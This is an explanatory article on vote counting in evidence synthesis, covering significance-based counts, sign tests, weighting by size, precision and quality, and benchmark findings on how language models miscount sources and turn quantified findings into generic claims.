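A writer can correctly report either that most trials favoured midwife-led care (first row) or that most trials, 11 of the 15, found no significant difference (last row). But writers often shorten "no significant difference" to "no difference", which makes the second claim wrong. Turnbull 1996, for example, is one of the 11, and its odds ratio of 2.3 is the largest in the table.

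### Minimum sizes and authors' conclusions

A minimum size makes sense when a smaller effect wouldn't change anyone's decision. If half of women are satisfied under other models of care, an odds ratio of 1.25 means about 56% are satisfied under midwife-led care. But the minimum is hard to choose. Raising it from 1.25 to 1.35 lowers the share of trials that pass from 53% to 47%, so "most" is no longer true. A small trial can also pass by luck. Turnbull 1996 had only 65 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.92 to 5.59.

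Going by the investigators' conclusions is quick because a reviewer or research agent can take them from the abstract, but it lets people with a stake in the result decide whether their own trial succeeded. Ten of the published antidepressant trials were presented as positive in their articles, but the FDA did not consider them positive.

Some reviewers mix the rules. McKenzie and Brennan describe a review of teaching quality improvement to clinicians. The reviewers classified results by statistical significance where the studies reported it, and otherwise counted any effect above 10% as beneficial or detrimental, depending on its direction. A study with a 12% improvement and a P value of 0.2 wouldn't count as beneficial, but it would if its investigators had left out the P value. McKenzie and Brennan warn that describing such a rule in detail can make it look more legitimate than it is.

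### Why counting significant results fails

*Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis* (Bushman and Wang, 2009) describes what it calls the conventional procedure. The reviewer sorts studies into three groups: significant and positive, significant and negative, and not significant. The largest group determines the verdict. For the midwife-care trials, the groups contain four, zero and 11 trials, so the verdict is "no effect".

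McKenzie and Brennan call counting studies by statistical significance "unacceptable". A small study can easily miss significance without ruling out a worthwhile effect, and the reviewer then counts it as showing no benefit. Finn 1997 and Johns 2004 had almost the same odds ratios, 1.4 and 1.38. Finn had 351 participants and a P value of 0.061, while Johns had 1,989 and a P value below 0.001, so only Johns counts as finding an effect.

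The chance that a study reaches significance when the effect is real is its power. Suppose a treatment works and ten independent studies each have a power of 30%. The chance that more than half of them reach significance is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.047$$

or about 5%. On average three of the ten will be significant, and there is an 85% chance that at least six won't be. A reviewer who counts this way should therefore expect to write "most studies found no effect" about a treatment that works.

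A power of 30% is low but not unusual, at least in psychology. *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research* (Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos, 2017) surveyed nearly 8,000 papers from 200 areas of research and found that the median of the areas' median powers was about 36%. At that power, the chance that more than half of ten studies will be significant is only 11%.

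More studies ought to help, but when power is low they make the count worse.

| Number of studies | Chance of a significant majority, power 30% | Chance of a significant majority, power 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 2% | 76% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90% |

Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, explain why. As studies accumulate, the share that reach significance settles at the power of a single study. If that power is 30%, a reviewer who requires more than half of the studies to be significant will almost certainly miss the effect once there are enough studies. McKenzie and Brennan credit Hedges and Vevea (1998) with showing that the power of the count tends to zero as the number of studies grows, except when the studies are large and the effects at least moderate. In those cases, each study has a good chance of detecting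 the effect on its own, as in the right-hand column. Song and Tseng trace the result to Hedges and Olkin (1980), which Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, also credits with showing that more evidence can lead to poorer decisions.

The share of significant results therefore depends on how large the studies are, even if the treatment's effect stays the same. With four times as many participants, each of the ten studies would have had a power of about 82%, and the chance that a majority found a significant effect would have been 98% instead of 5%. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) presents a way to estimate how much higher the expected share of significant results in real experiments would have been if every sample had been larger by the same factor.

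Counting by significance can also exaggerate the support for an effect, because journals are less likely to publish non-significant results. Small studies can exaggerate it too. In an example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, two of three studies found a significant effect, but they had only 50 participants between them. The third had 550 and found an effect close to zero.

Song and Tseng also compared counting significant studies with other methods on real data, looking for genes whose activity differs in people with a disease. Counting identified no genes for depression or diabetes. Using each gene's largest P value from any study, a method meant to find genes that differ in every study, identified 310 for depression and 85 for diabetes. The true list is unknown, so some of those may be false. But counting reduces every P value to a yes or a no, which treats 0.051 and 0.95 alike.

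### Counting directions and the sign test

McKenzie and Brennan instead propose ignoring statistical significance and recording only the direction of each estimate. In the least informative version of the midwife data, 10 of the 12 trials with a known direction favour midwife-led care. The sign test measures how surprising that split would be if the model of care made no difference.

In that case, each trial would be as likely to favour one side as the other, like a coin toss. Twelve coins can land in $2^{12}$, or 4,096, ways. Ten heads come up in 66 of them, 11 heads in 12 and 12 heads in one, so 79 ways give at least ten heads. A result of ten to two against midwife-led care would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the probability:

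$$P = 2 \times \frac{66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.039$$

If one more trial had gone the other way, making it nine of 12, P would have been 0.15.

The same share can be strong or weak evidence depending on the number of studies. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) applied the test to a Cochrane review of housing improvements for warmth and energy efficiency. Five studies reported better general health and one reported worse. That is 83%, the same share as ten of 12, but P is 0.22. The test leaves out studies with conflicting or unclear results. There was one such study for general health and four for respiratory health, but the remaining studies split five to one for both outcomes, so P was the same.

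Hilton Boon and Thomson advise against using the sign test if publication bias is likely. Some reviewers omit it when there are few studies, as in *Effects of β‐hydroxy β‐methylbutyrate (HMB) supplementation on muscle mass, function, and other outcomes in patients with cancer*, which counts the directions of effects without it.

The Wilson method, one of two that McKenzie and Brennan suggest, reproduces their 95% confidence interval of 55% to 95% for the share in favour. With $\hat p = 10/12$, $n = 12$ and $z = 1.96$, the limits are

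$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

So even if these 12 trials are a fair sample, the share of all such trials in favour could be anything from a narrow majority to nearly all.

A bare majority is weak evidence of an effect when the reviewer counts only the direction of each result. If a treatment does nothing, about half the trials will still favour it, so with 15 trials there is an even chance that "most trials favoured the treatment" is true. But the sign test is far better than a count of significant results at detecting a treatment that works. In the earlier example of ten studies with 30% power, if the estimates are normally distributed around the true effect, each has about a 92% chance of falling on the correct side, and the sign test will give a P value under 0.05 about 83% of the time.

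### An objection to the sign test

Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, takes the same ten-of-12 example and argues that both the test and the interval are inappropriate. They assume that every trial has the same chance of a favourable estimate. In reality, that chance depends on the trial. In the simplest case, where each trial estimates the mean of one group, it is

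$$\pi_i = \Phi\left(\sqrt{N_i}\,\delta_i\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of participants in trial $i$, $\delta_i$ is the true effect in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ converts a value on the standard normal scale into a probability. If the true effect is zero in every trial, each chance is one half and the coin-toss model is correct. Otherwise the chances usually differ.

In his most extreme example, the treatment truly helps in ten trials and harms in two. Each of the first ten has only a 55% chance of a favourable estimate, because its effect or sample is so small, and each of the other two has a 5% chance. The sign test is then five times as likely to find significant harm (2.5%) as significant benefit (0.5%). In simulations, the 95% interval contained the true share, ten of 12, only about 12% of the time.

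Nikolakopoulos acknowledges that his examples are extreme. His objection doesn't undermine the P value of 0.039 as evidence against "midwife-led care made no difference in any trial", since the coin-toss model is correct under that assumption. The objection applies more strongly to the interval of 55% to 95%, which is risky to read as the share of trials in which midwife-led care truly helped, because an estimate can favour a treatment by luck. Nikolakopoulos suggests that reviewers could omit claims of significance here and plot the directions.

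Even without this problem, a count of directions ignores the size and precision of the effects. Ten of 12 would still give P = 0.039 if all ten favourable odds ratios were 1.01, and Turnbull's 65 participants count for as much as Johns's 1,989. The count also can't help a woman decide whether the difference in satisfaction is important enough to affect her choice of care. Statistical significance wouldn't settle that either, because a difference between 51% and 50% satisfaction would be significant in a trial with 20,000 women per group.

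### Counting without stating the rule

McKenzie and Brennan warn about unintended vote counting in phrases such as "most studies found" and "few studies". Their examples also include "3 of 10 studies showed improvement", which has a count and a denominator but no support rule.

If ten studies each have 30% power, on average three will find a significant effect, but about nine will find an effect in the direction of the true one. A writer who counts significant results might therefore report "3 of 10". A reader who assumes that this counts directions will think that seven studies favoured the comparison, when perhaps only one did.

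McKenzie and Brennan point out that when a review leaves out the synthesis, readers have to make sense of the separate results themselves and may end up counting the significant ones.

The rule can be stated in a sentence or two. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies to sustain chronic disease prevention interventions* explains that its reviewers counted the direction of effect, regardless of significance, size or the investigators' opinions, and that a study can therefore count as positive without a significant result. A reader who has the studies can apply that rule and compare their counts with the review's.

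### When to pool instead of counting

If the studies report effect sizes and their precision, or enough data to calculate them, reviewers should normally report a pooled estimate instead of a count. Bushman and Wang recommend counting alone only when reviewers can't calculate an effect size from any of the studies. If they can for some studies, they can pool those, count the others and combine the two estimates.

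The midwife-care chapter gives odds ratios with confidence intervals for the 12 trials that did not ask about the birth partner's satisfaction. These trials show how much a count can miss:

- Three of the 12 significantly favour midwife-led care, so "most trials found no significant difference" is true.
- Nine of the 12 favour it in direction, which gives a sign-test P value of 0.15.
- A standard random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives a pooled odds ratio of about 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.48.

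In these invented data, the pooled result is fairly clear evidence of a modest benefit, which neither count shows. If the ten studies with 30% power were equally large and shared the same true effect, pooling them would detect that effect over 99% of the time.

In the chapter's scenario, the reviewers decline to pool the 12 trials because the satisfaction measures differ too much. This can be reasonable, but McKenzie and Brennan note that arguments against pooling diverse studies apply equally to counting them. An average can also mislead if a treatment helps in some settings and harms in others. For such cases they suggest adding a prediction interval, which gives a likely range for the true effect in an individual study. The interval for the 12 trials runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so midwife-led care could be less satisfying than other care in some places even though it is more satisfying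 on average.

Reviewers who have effect sizes but no measure of precision can report the median and the spread. For all 15 midwife-care trials, the median odds ratio is 1.32, and the middle half of the ratios lie between 1.02 and 1.53. Readers can see from these figures, but not from "12 of 15", that the typical effect was modest.

Neither a pooled estimate nor a count can correct for badly run or unpublished trials. McKenzie and Brennan advise reviewers who have major concerns about bias to present the individual results in tables and plots.

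## Weighting: when studies do not count equally

Suppose that ten trials have compared a painkiller with a placebo. Seven trials with 50 participants each favour the painkiller, and three trials with 1,000 participants each favour the placebo. Two reviewers can accept the same trials and agree on which ones found a benefit, yet disagree about whether "most of the evidence" favours the painkiller. A reviewer who counts every trial equally can say that it does, because 70% of the trials favour the painkiller. A reviewer who counts participants can call that false, because only 350 of the 3,350 participants, or about 10%, were in those trials.

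### Four kinds of weight

The reviewers all calculated the share $p = \sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$, where $s_i = 1$ if trial $i$ favours the painkiller, but chose different weights, $w_i$. In the table, $N_i$ is the number of participants in a trial, $SE_i$ is the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance), and $Q_i$ is a quality score from 0 to 1.

| Weights | Formula | Question answered | Share favouring the painkiller |
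|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $w_i = 1$ | What share of the trials favour it? | 70% |
| Participants | $w_i = N_i$ | What share of the participants were in trials that favour it? | 10% |
| Precision | $w_i = 1/SE_i^2$ | What share of the statistical information comes from trials that favour it? | 10% |
| Quality score | $w_i = Q_i$ | What share of the total quality score belongs to trials that favour it? | 51% |

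The last figure assumes that a reviewer scored each small trial 0.4 and each large one 0.9. If she had given the large trials 0.95, the share would have been 49.6%, and "most" would have been false.

Precision weights, which come from meta-analysis, are one divided by each study's variance (the square of its standard error). Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, chapter 10 of the Cochrane Handbook, that these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. For the painkiller trials, weighting by precision gives the same share as weighting by number of participants if pain scores vary equally in every trial and each trial splits its participants evenly between the two groups. The variance is then inversely proportional to the number of participants.

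With yes-or-no outcomes, a study's weight by sample size can differ from its weight by precision. In the made-up midwife-care data, Flint 1989 has 84% as many women as Biro 2000 (531 versus 631), but its estimate is only 54% as precise, because much of the information about the odds ratio comes from the women who weren't satisfied, and Flint had few of them.

### The effective number of studies

Unequal weights can leave a proportion resting on very few trials. The effective number of studies measures how concentrated the weights are:

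$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{3350^2}{7 \times 50^2 + 3 \times 1000^2} \approx 3.7$$

With equal weights, the formula gives ten, the actual number of trials. If one trial had nearly all the weight, the result would be close to one. When the painkiller trials are weighted by number of participants, each large trial has 30% of the total weight and each small one has 1.5%, so the result is a little over three.

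With an effective number of 3.7, the participant-weighted share is about as sensitive to chance as a plain share of three or four trials, assuming that the trials are independent and each has the same chance of favouring the painkiller. If one large trial had gone the other way, the weighted share would have risen from 10% to 40%, while the plain share would have risen only from 70% to 80%. But a low effective number doesn't make the data poor, since three trials of 1,000 people can estimate an effect very well.

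Weighting can also make a majority larger, as it does for the 12 trials of midwife care that did not measure the birth partner's satisfaction. The table uses the odds ratios and confidence intervals that McKenzie and Brennan report for these trials.

| Weights | Share favouring midwife-led care | Weight of the three most precise trials | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 25% | 12 |
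| Precision | 91% | 65% | 6.3 |
| Precision, random-effects | 83% | 41% | 10.1 |

For random-effects weights, the formula becomes $w_i = 1/(SE_i^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the estimated variance of the true effects between trials. Adding the same amount to every trial's variance makes the weights more equal. Deeks and colleagues explain that small studies are more useful for learning how effects vary than for estimating a single effect shared by all studies.

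A writer who says only that she "weighted the trials by precision" could therefore report either 83% or 91%.

### "Most studies", "most of the evidence" and "the weight of evidence"

"Most studies" suggests equal weights, because people count studies. It would be odd to call three of the ten painkiller trials "most of the studies" just because they are large.

"Most of the evidence" does not specify what is being counted. The sentence is true of the painkiller if "evidence" means the number of papers, but false if it means the amount of data collected. The second reading is probably more natural when the studies differ greatly in size, but a verifier cannot tell from the sentence which one the writer intended.

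"The weight of evidence" suggests that someone gave stronger studies more weight. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether "stronger" meant larger, more precise or less biased, or whether the writer calculated anything. She may have read the ten abstracts and formed an impression, which could be sound but which a verifier can't recalculate.

### A weighted share is not an effect estimate

Because participant weights take account of the size of each trial, the resulting share can look like the result of a meta-analysis. Deeks and colleagues define the pooled effect as

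$$\frac{\sum w_i Y_i}{\sum w_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect estimated in trial $i$. This is the formula for the weighted share with $Y_i$ in place of $s_i$. The substitution matters because $s_i$ records only whether a trial favoured the painkiller, while $Y_i$ records by how much.

Two versions of the painkiller trials show the difference. Both use a 100-point pain scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

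- In the first version, the small trials each find 10 points less pain with the painkiller, and the large trials each find half a point more. The pooled estimate is 0.6 points less pain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 points more to 2.0 points less.
- In the second version, the small trials each find one point less pain and the large trials each find five points more. The pooled estimate is 4.4 points more pain.

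The participant-weighted share is 10% in both versions. In the first, the best estimate slightly favors the painkiller, even though 90% of the participants were in trials that went against it. In the second, the painkiller seems to make pain worse.

The 10% is also easy to mistake for the share of people who benefited. About half the participants in the favourable trials took the placebo, and some of those who took the painkiller presumably got no relief from it.

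A meta-analysis compares the groups within each trial before it averages the results. According to Cochrane's training slides, adding up all the patients as though they had taken part in one big trial breaks the randomisation and gives the wrong answer. Suppose that in a trial in mild illness, 300 people get a treatment and 100 get a placebo, and 80% of each group recover. In a trial in severe illness, 100 get the treatment and 300 get the placebo, and 40% of each group recover. There is no difference between the groups in either trial. Adding the patients together gives recovery rates of 70% on the treatment (280 of 400) and 50% on the placebo (200 of 400), only because more of the treated patients had the mild illness.

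### The dispute over quality scores

The number of participants and the precision don't measure how well a trial was run. A large trial in which patients knew what they were taking can give a precise but badly biased answer. Some reviewers drop such trials from the count, while others reduce their weight based on total points from a checklist.

Jüni and colleagues (1999) tested whether it matters which quality scale a reviewer uses. They used 25 scales to divide the 17 trials in a meta-analysis into high and low quality. The trials compared low-molecular-weight heparin with an older kind of heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery.

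| Number of scales | High-quality trials | Low-quality trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Newer heparin not significantly better | Newer heparin better |
| 7 | Newer heparin better | Newer heparin not significantly better |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

Depending on the scale, a reviewer could therefore have concluded that the benefit was an artefact of bad trials or that bad trials had hidden it. The overall scores were not significantly associated with the size of the effect, but whether outcome assessors knew which drug a patient had received was. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%.

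The scales contained different questions, so the fault might lie in the questions and not in the scoring. In *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) applied the same 14-item checklist to 28 studies of ultrasound for a urinary condition in children and combined the answers in five ways. Among the 16 studies of one type of ultrasound, a study by Bergius came first under one scheme and joint ninth under another. Better studies of this type appeared to report higher accuracy under four schemes but lower accuracy under the fifth. The fifth scheme gave every item equal points, as one of the other four did, but gave half marks for "unclear". Nearly all these comparisons were too imprecise to rule out no difference, so they show that the scoring can reverse a reviewer's conclusion, but not which conclusion was right.

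Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) object to the weights themselves. They argue that quality has many dimensions, which vary by application and are hard to judge from published reports. Even if a single number could capture quality, weighting by it would still give a biased estimate. Suppose a treatment does nothing, good trials find no effect, and an equal number of equally precise bad trials find a benefit of 10 points. If the good trials get a weight of 0.9 and the bad trials 0.4, the average is 3.1 points. This is closer to zero than the 5 points that equal weights would give, but it is still biased. They consider such weighting justified only if it reduces chance error by more than enough to offset the bias.

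Greenland had criticized quality scoring more harshly in 1994, calling it "perhaps the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity", as quoted in the University of Bristol's slides *Investigating and dealing with bias*.

In defence of quality weights, Doi argues that conventional models discard tangible information about the studies, and that critics had judged quality scores by how well they tracked the size and direction of bias. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) proposes an adjustment based on measured differences in the studies' methods. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* gives the weight as roughly $Q_i/SE_i^2$ plus a correction that prevents negative weights. Reviewers still use the model, for example in *Risk factors for stoma outlet obstruction*.

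### Showing the results by quality instead

The usual alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and show how the results differ with study quality. *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* has "Do not use quality scales" as its first principle. McKenzie and Brennan's model write-up of the midwife data gives the count for all the trials with a known direction and then the count for those at low risk of bias. They also describe the harvest plot, in which each study is a bar whose height can show its risk of bias.

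The original critics recommended methods slightly different from two separate counts. Jüni and colleagues wanted reviewers to assess a trial's relevant features one by one and explore how each affected the results. Greenland and O'Rourke preferred a statistical model of the separate quality items. These methods may not work everywhere, because Balk and colleagues found, in *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), that individual quality measures were not reliably associated with effect size across medical fields. They accept that a specific measure may be useful in fields where evidence supports it.

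Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues criticise reporting results separately by study quality. In *Stratification by quality-induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials*, they reanalysed the meta-analysis with the 25 scales and blamed its inconsistent conclusions on the division into groups. They argue that studies with larger effects or less precision tend to be of lower quality, so a precise study in the low-quality group is more likely to have a large effect. This links precision to effect size within the group, even if there is no such link among the studies as a whole. They recommend a method that keeps all the studies together.

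Their objection is a good reason not to treat the pooled effect in the "high-quality" group as the true one. But it comes from a reanalysis of one meta-analysis, and Doi, who developed the quality-effects model, is a co-author. The objection also applies less to two counts printed side by side, as long as nobody presents the second as a corrected version of the first. A quality-weighted share is harder to defend, because a reader who disagrees with the scores can't recover the plain count from it.

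### The case for equal weights

Equal weights are usually right for a claim about what a literature reports, because a trial of 1,000 people is still one trial. Similarly, giving longer papers more weight would not improve the accuracy of the finding that 97% of climate abstracts that take a position on human-caused warming endorse it.

Equal weights are also easier to check. A verifier needs only a list of the studies and which side each one falls on. For participant weights, she also needs the size of every study, which the Handbook chapter doesn't give for four of its 15 midwife-care trials. For quality weights, she has to accept somebody's scoring or repeat it. A writer who can choose the weights after seeing the results can often choose which side has the majority. In the painkiller example, the options in the first table range from 10% to 70%.

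There is also a statistical argument for giving small trials substantial weight. If the painkiller's true effect varied greatly between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 points, each trial, whatever its size, would be informative mainly because it added another hospital. The random-effects weights would then be nearly equal, and the favourable share would be 64%.

This argument fails if the small trials are a biased selection. Deeks and colleagues warn that when small studies differ systematically from large ones, perhaps because unfavourable small studies stayed unpublished, random-effects weights make the bias worse. Equal weights give small studies even more influence. The painkiller trials have this pattern, with every small trial on one side and every large one on the other, so the 70% is poor evidence that the painkiller works, although it is the correct share of trials that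 favoured it. A writer can make this difference clear by adding the trial sizes: "seven of the ten trials favoured the painkiller, but the other three had 3,000 of the 3,350 participants".

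## How language models count sources and word the result

Suppose a research agent has read 20 trials of a painkiller, and 11 of them found a benefit under the unit, support rule and weights that its user prefers. The agent might still miscount and report that nine trials found a benefit. Or it might count correctly but write "the painkiller relieves pain", which omits the count, or "trials consistently found a benefit", which suggests a much higher one. A verifier can catch the miscount by recounting the trials, but that won't catch the bad wording, because the agent's count was correct.

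### Counting items in a long text

In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions whose answers depend on nearly every item in a long text. They filled each text with short items from existing datasets, such as news stories that each belong to one of four topics. The model had to categorize each item and then answer questions about the whole set, such as which category was most common, how many items it contained, or whether it became more common after a certain date.

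The table gives some of the average scores as percentages. Text length is in thousands of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

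A news story is about 90 tokens long, so the shortest of these texts holds about 85 stories and the longest nearly 1,400. An agent given 100 abstracts of 300 tokens each would read about 30,000 tokens, which is close to the length in the middle column, but it would have fewer items to count.

These scores include partial credit for wrong totals. If the true number is $y$ and the model answers $\hat y$, the answer gets $0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$ points, so an error of one gets 0.75 and an error of five gets 0.24. A model that was always off by one would score 75% on these questions without ever giving a correct total.

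The scores are also weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform. Bertsch and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to help analyse their results but listed no score for it.

Bertsch and colleagues repeated the test with the correct category printed beside each item to find out whether the models were misclassifying items or failing to add them up. The four models tested this way scored 0.8 to 10.9 points higher, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and combining the items. But the researchers had chosen items that are easy to classify and had removed those that two screening models both got wrong. Deciding whether a trial "found a benefit" is often much harder than deciding whether a news story is about sport, so a research agent may make more classification errors.

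On texts of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing in 64% of cases because it used up its output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. A wrong total is harder to notice than a missing answer because it looks like a correct one.

For a second set of questions, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast play Dungeons & Dragons, because fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it used a simple search tool, with up to five steps and the ability to run code, than when it read one or two whole transcripts. Research agents may have the same problem because they usually see only what their searches return, although a better search tool might have done better.

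In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) compared aggregation with looking up a single fact. Looking up a fact might mean finding the monthly rent in one lease, while aggregation might mean counting a landlord's leases or producing a sum, a comparison or a complete list. Roig filled a database with invented leases, employees and sales visits and generated documents from it, so he knew the correct answer to every question in advance.

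Aggregation was harder than finding single facts for every model tested on the larger collections, but not for every model on the smaller ones. With 110 documents (32,000 tokens), nine of the 33 open-weight models scored higher on aggregation than on single facts. With 369 documents (128,000 tokens), all 24 models that could read that much scored lower on aggregation. Qwen3-Next-80B, the best model overall at that length, got 94.0% of the single-document questions right and 80.8% of the aggregation questions. With 637 documents, its single-document score fell by about 5 points to 88.8%, and its aggregation score fell by about 21 points to 59.6%. An agent that passes a test of single citations with 600 documents may therefore still be unable to count them correctly.

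### Why exact totals fail as the items increase

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced the task to little more than counting. They scattered between one and 20 short records through a passage of up to 20,000 tokens and asked the models how many there were. They ran 12 comparisons between answering immediately and reasoning step by step first, using open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

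When the models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy fell as the number of records rose, even in passages of only 1,000 tokens. Median accuracy was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and zero with 20. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over all record counts and passage lengths.

The researchers then examined attention and internal states in two of the models. A model that answers without reasoning first spreads its attention over all the records, and its internal states for neighbouring counts overlap. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier that used these states to predict how many records the model had passed was right only 46% of the time. When the model reasoned first, it listed the records one by one, its attention moved to the next record each time, and the classifier was right 98% of the time.

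Listing the records helps, but each step is another chance to go wrong. If the model fails at each of $N$ records independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of an exact total is approximately

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

which falls quickly as the number of records grows.

| Items to count | 1% error per item | 2% error per item | 5% error per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
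| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

A model that reads each study correctly 98% of the time therefore has only a 13% chance of counting 100 studies without a mistake. Longer texts also increase the error rate per item. Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning step by step, counted five records correctly every time in a passage of 1,000 tokens, but only 43% of the time in one of 20,000 tokens. By the formula, that is an error rate of about 15% per record.

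Shan and colleagues call this explanation heuristic, and real errors may not be independent. A model that doesn't recognise one trial's way of reporting pain will probably miss every trial that reports it that way.

A wrong count doesn't always make "most" wrong, however. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of overlooking each favourable trial, and takes the total of 20 trials from a list of references. If 17 are favourable, it would have to overlook at least seven of them to lose the majority, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. If 11 are favourable, it would only have to overlook at least one, and the chance is 43%.

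If the agent also counts the nine unfavourable trials in the close case, with the same 5% chance of overlooking each, some of the errors cancel and the chance of losing the majority falls from 43% to about 7%. This works only if the agent is equally likely to overlook both kinds of trial, but an unfavourable result in one line of a table is easier to miss than a favourable one in the abstract.

### Leaving the addition to a program

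One remedy is to let the model decide what to count and have a program do the counting, since computers add reliably. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for questions about an agent's own history, such as how often it opened a fridge in a simulated home. The system turns the history into a table with one row per step. The model then writes a query that specifies which steps to search, which condition a row must meet, and whether to count, list or group the rows. A program runs the query and returns the result with the step numbers of the matching rows.

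The program raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8% on a test for which the researchers had extracted the correct events from the raw logs. It raised the share of exactly correct answers from 35.2% to 49.0% on 776 questions about the histories of software projects. The gain was much smaller on AMA-Bench, a broader set of 2,496 questions about agents' histories, where accuracy rose from 69.8% to 71.1%. Many of those questions don't require counting.

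The largest group of remaining system errors came from queries that described the wrong events. The program counts whatever rows a query matches, so a wrong query can produce a wrong answer even when the counting is accurate. If an agent searches 40 papers for "death" and the papers all use "mortality", the program will find no matches, and the agent may report that no trial recorded a death. Yang and colleagues guard against this by discarding any query that matches nothing, reasoning that an empty result usually indicates a bad query and not a true zero.

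Their rows came from logs, and a program could read much of the information directly from them. For a table of trials, a person or a model would have to fill in a column for "found a benefit". A reader could then check that column row by row, which is an advantage over a total that a model produced in one go.

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the separate query by keeping a tally while the model reads. For each relevant record, the system converts the record's identity into a code and updates a small, fixed block of memory. A record with the same identity produces the same code and leaves the tally unchanged, so the system counts only distinct items. With a million records, its estimates were off by 1.6% on average. On 1,200 of the *OOLONG* tasks, it reached 91.1% accuracy with a Qwen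 model and 99.3% with a Gemma model.

An ordinary list would do the same job exactly for a few hundred studies, since the fixed memory only matters with very large numbers. The tally would count two papers from one trial as one only if an earlier step had given them the same identity, and GPT-5.5 got that step wrong for the erenumab papers.

### From a quantified finding to a generic

An agent that correctly arrives at a count of 11 out of 20 sources must still put the result into words. It could write "most", which some models use freely for percentages in the fifties, or leave out the quantifier.

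Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The summaries covered abstracts from science and medical journals (4,300) and full medical articles (600). The researchers called a conclusion generalised if it was a generic, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the treatment reduces pain" is both a generic and in the present tense, while "the treatment reduced pain in most participants" meets none of the three criteria.

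In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one. A summary of several studies would make the same change if it turned "10 of the 12 trials favoured midwife-led care" into "midwife-led care improves satisfaction". The second version makes a claim about the care itself instead of the trials, and it leaves a verifier with no count to check. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only summaries of single texts, though, so they didn't measure how often models do this when they summarise many studies.

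The models differed widely in how often they generalised. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Round of testing | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | From January 2024 | 19 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | From January 2024 | 34 | 46 |
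| GPT-4 Turbo | From January 2024 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | From January 2024 | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | March 2025 | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | March 2025 | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | March 2025 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse by this measure for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. As of March 2025, this was true within the Claude and LLaMA families, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and later models may differ. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, seemed to help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

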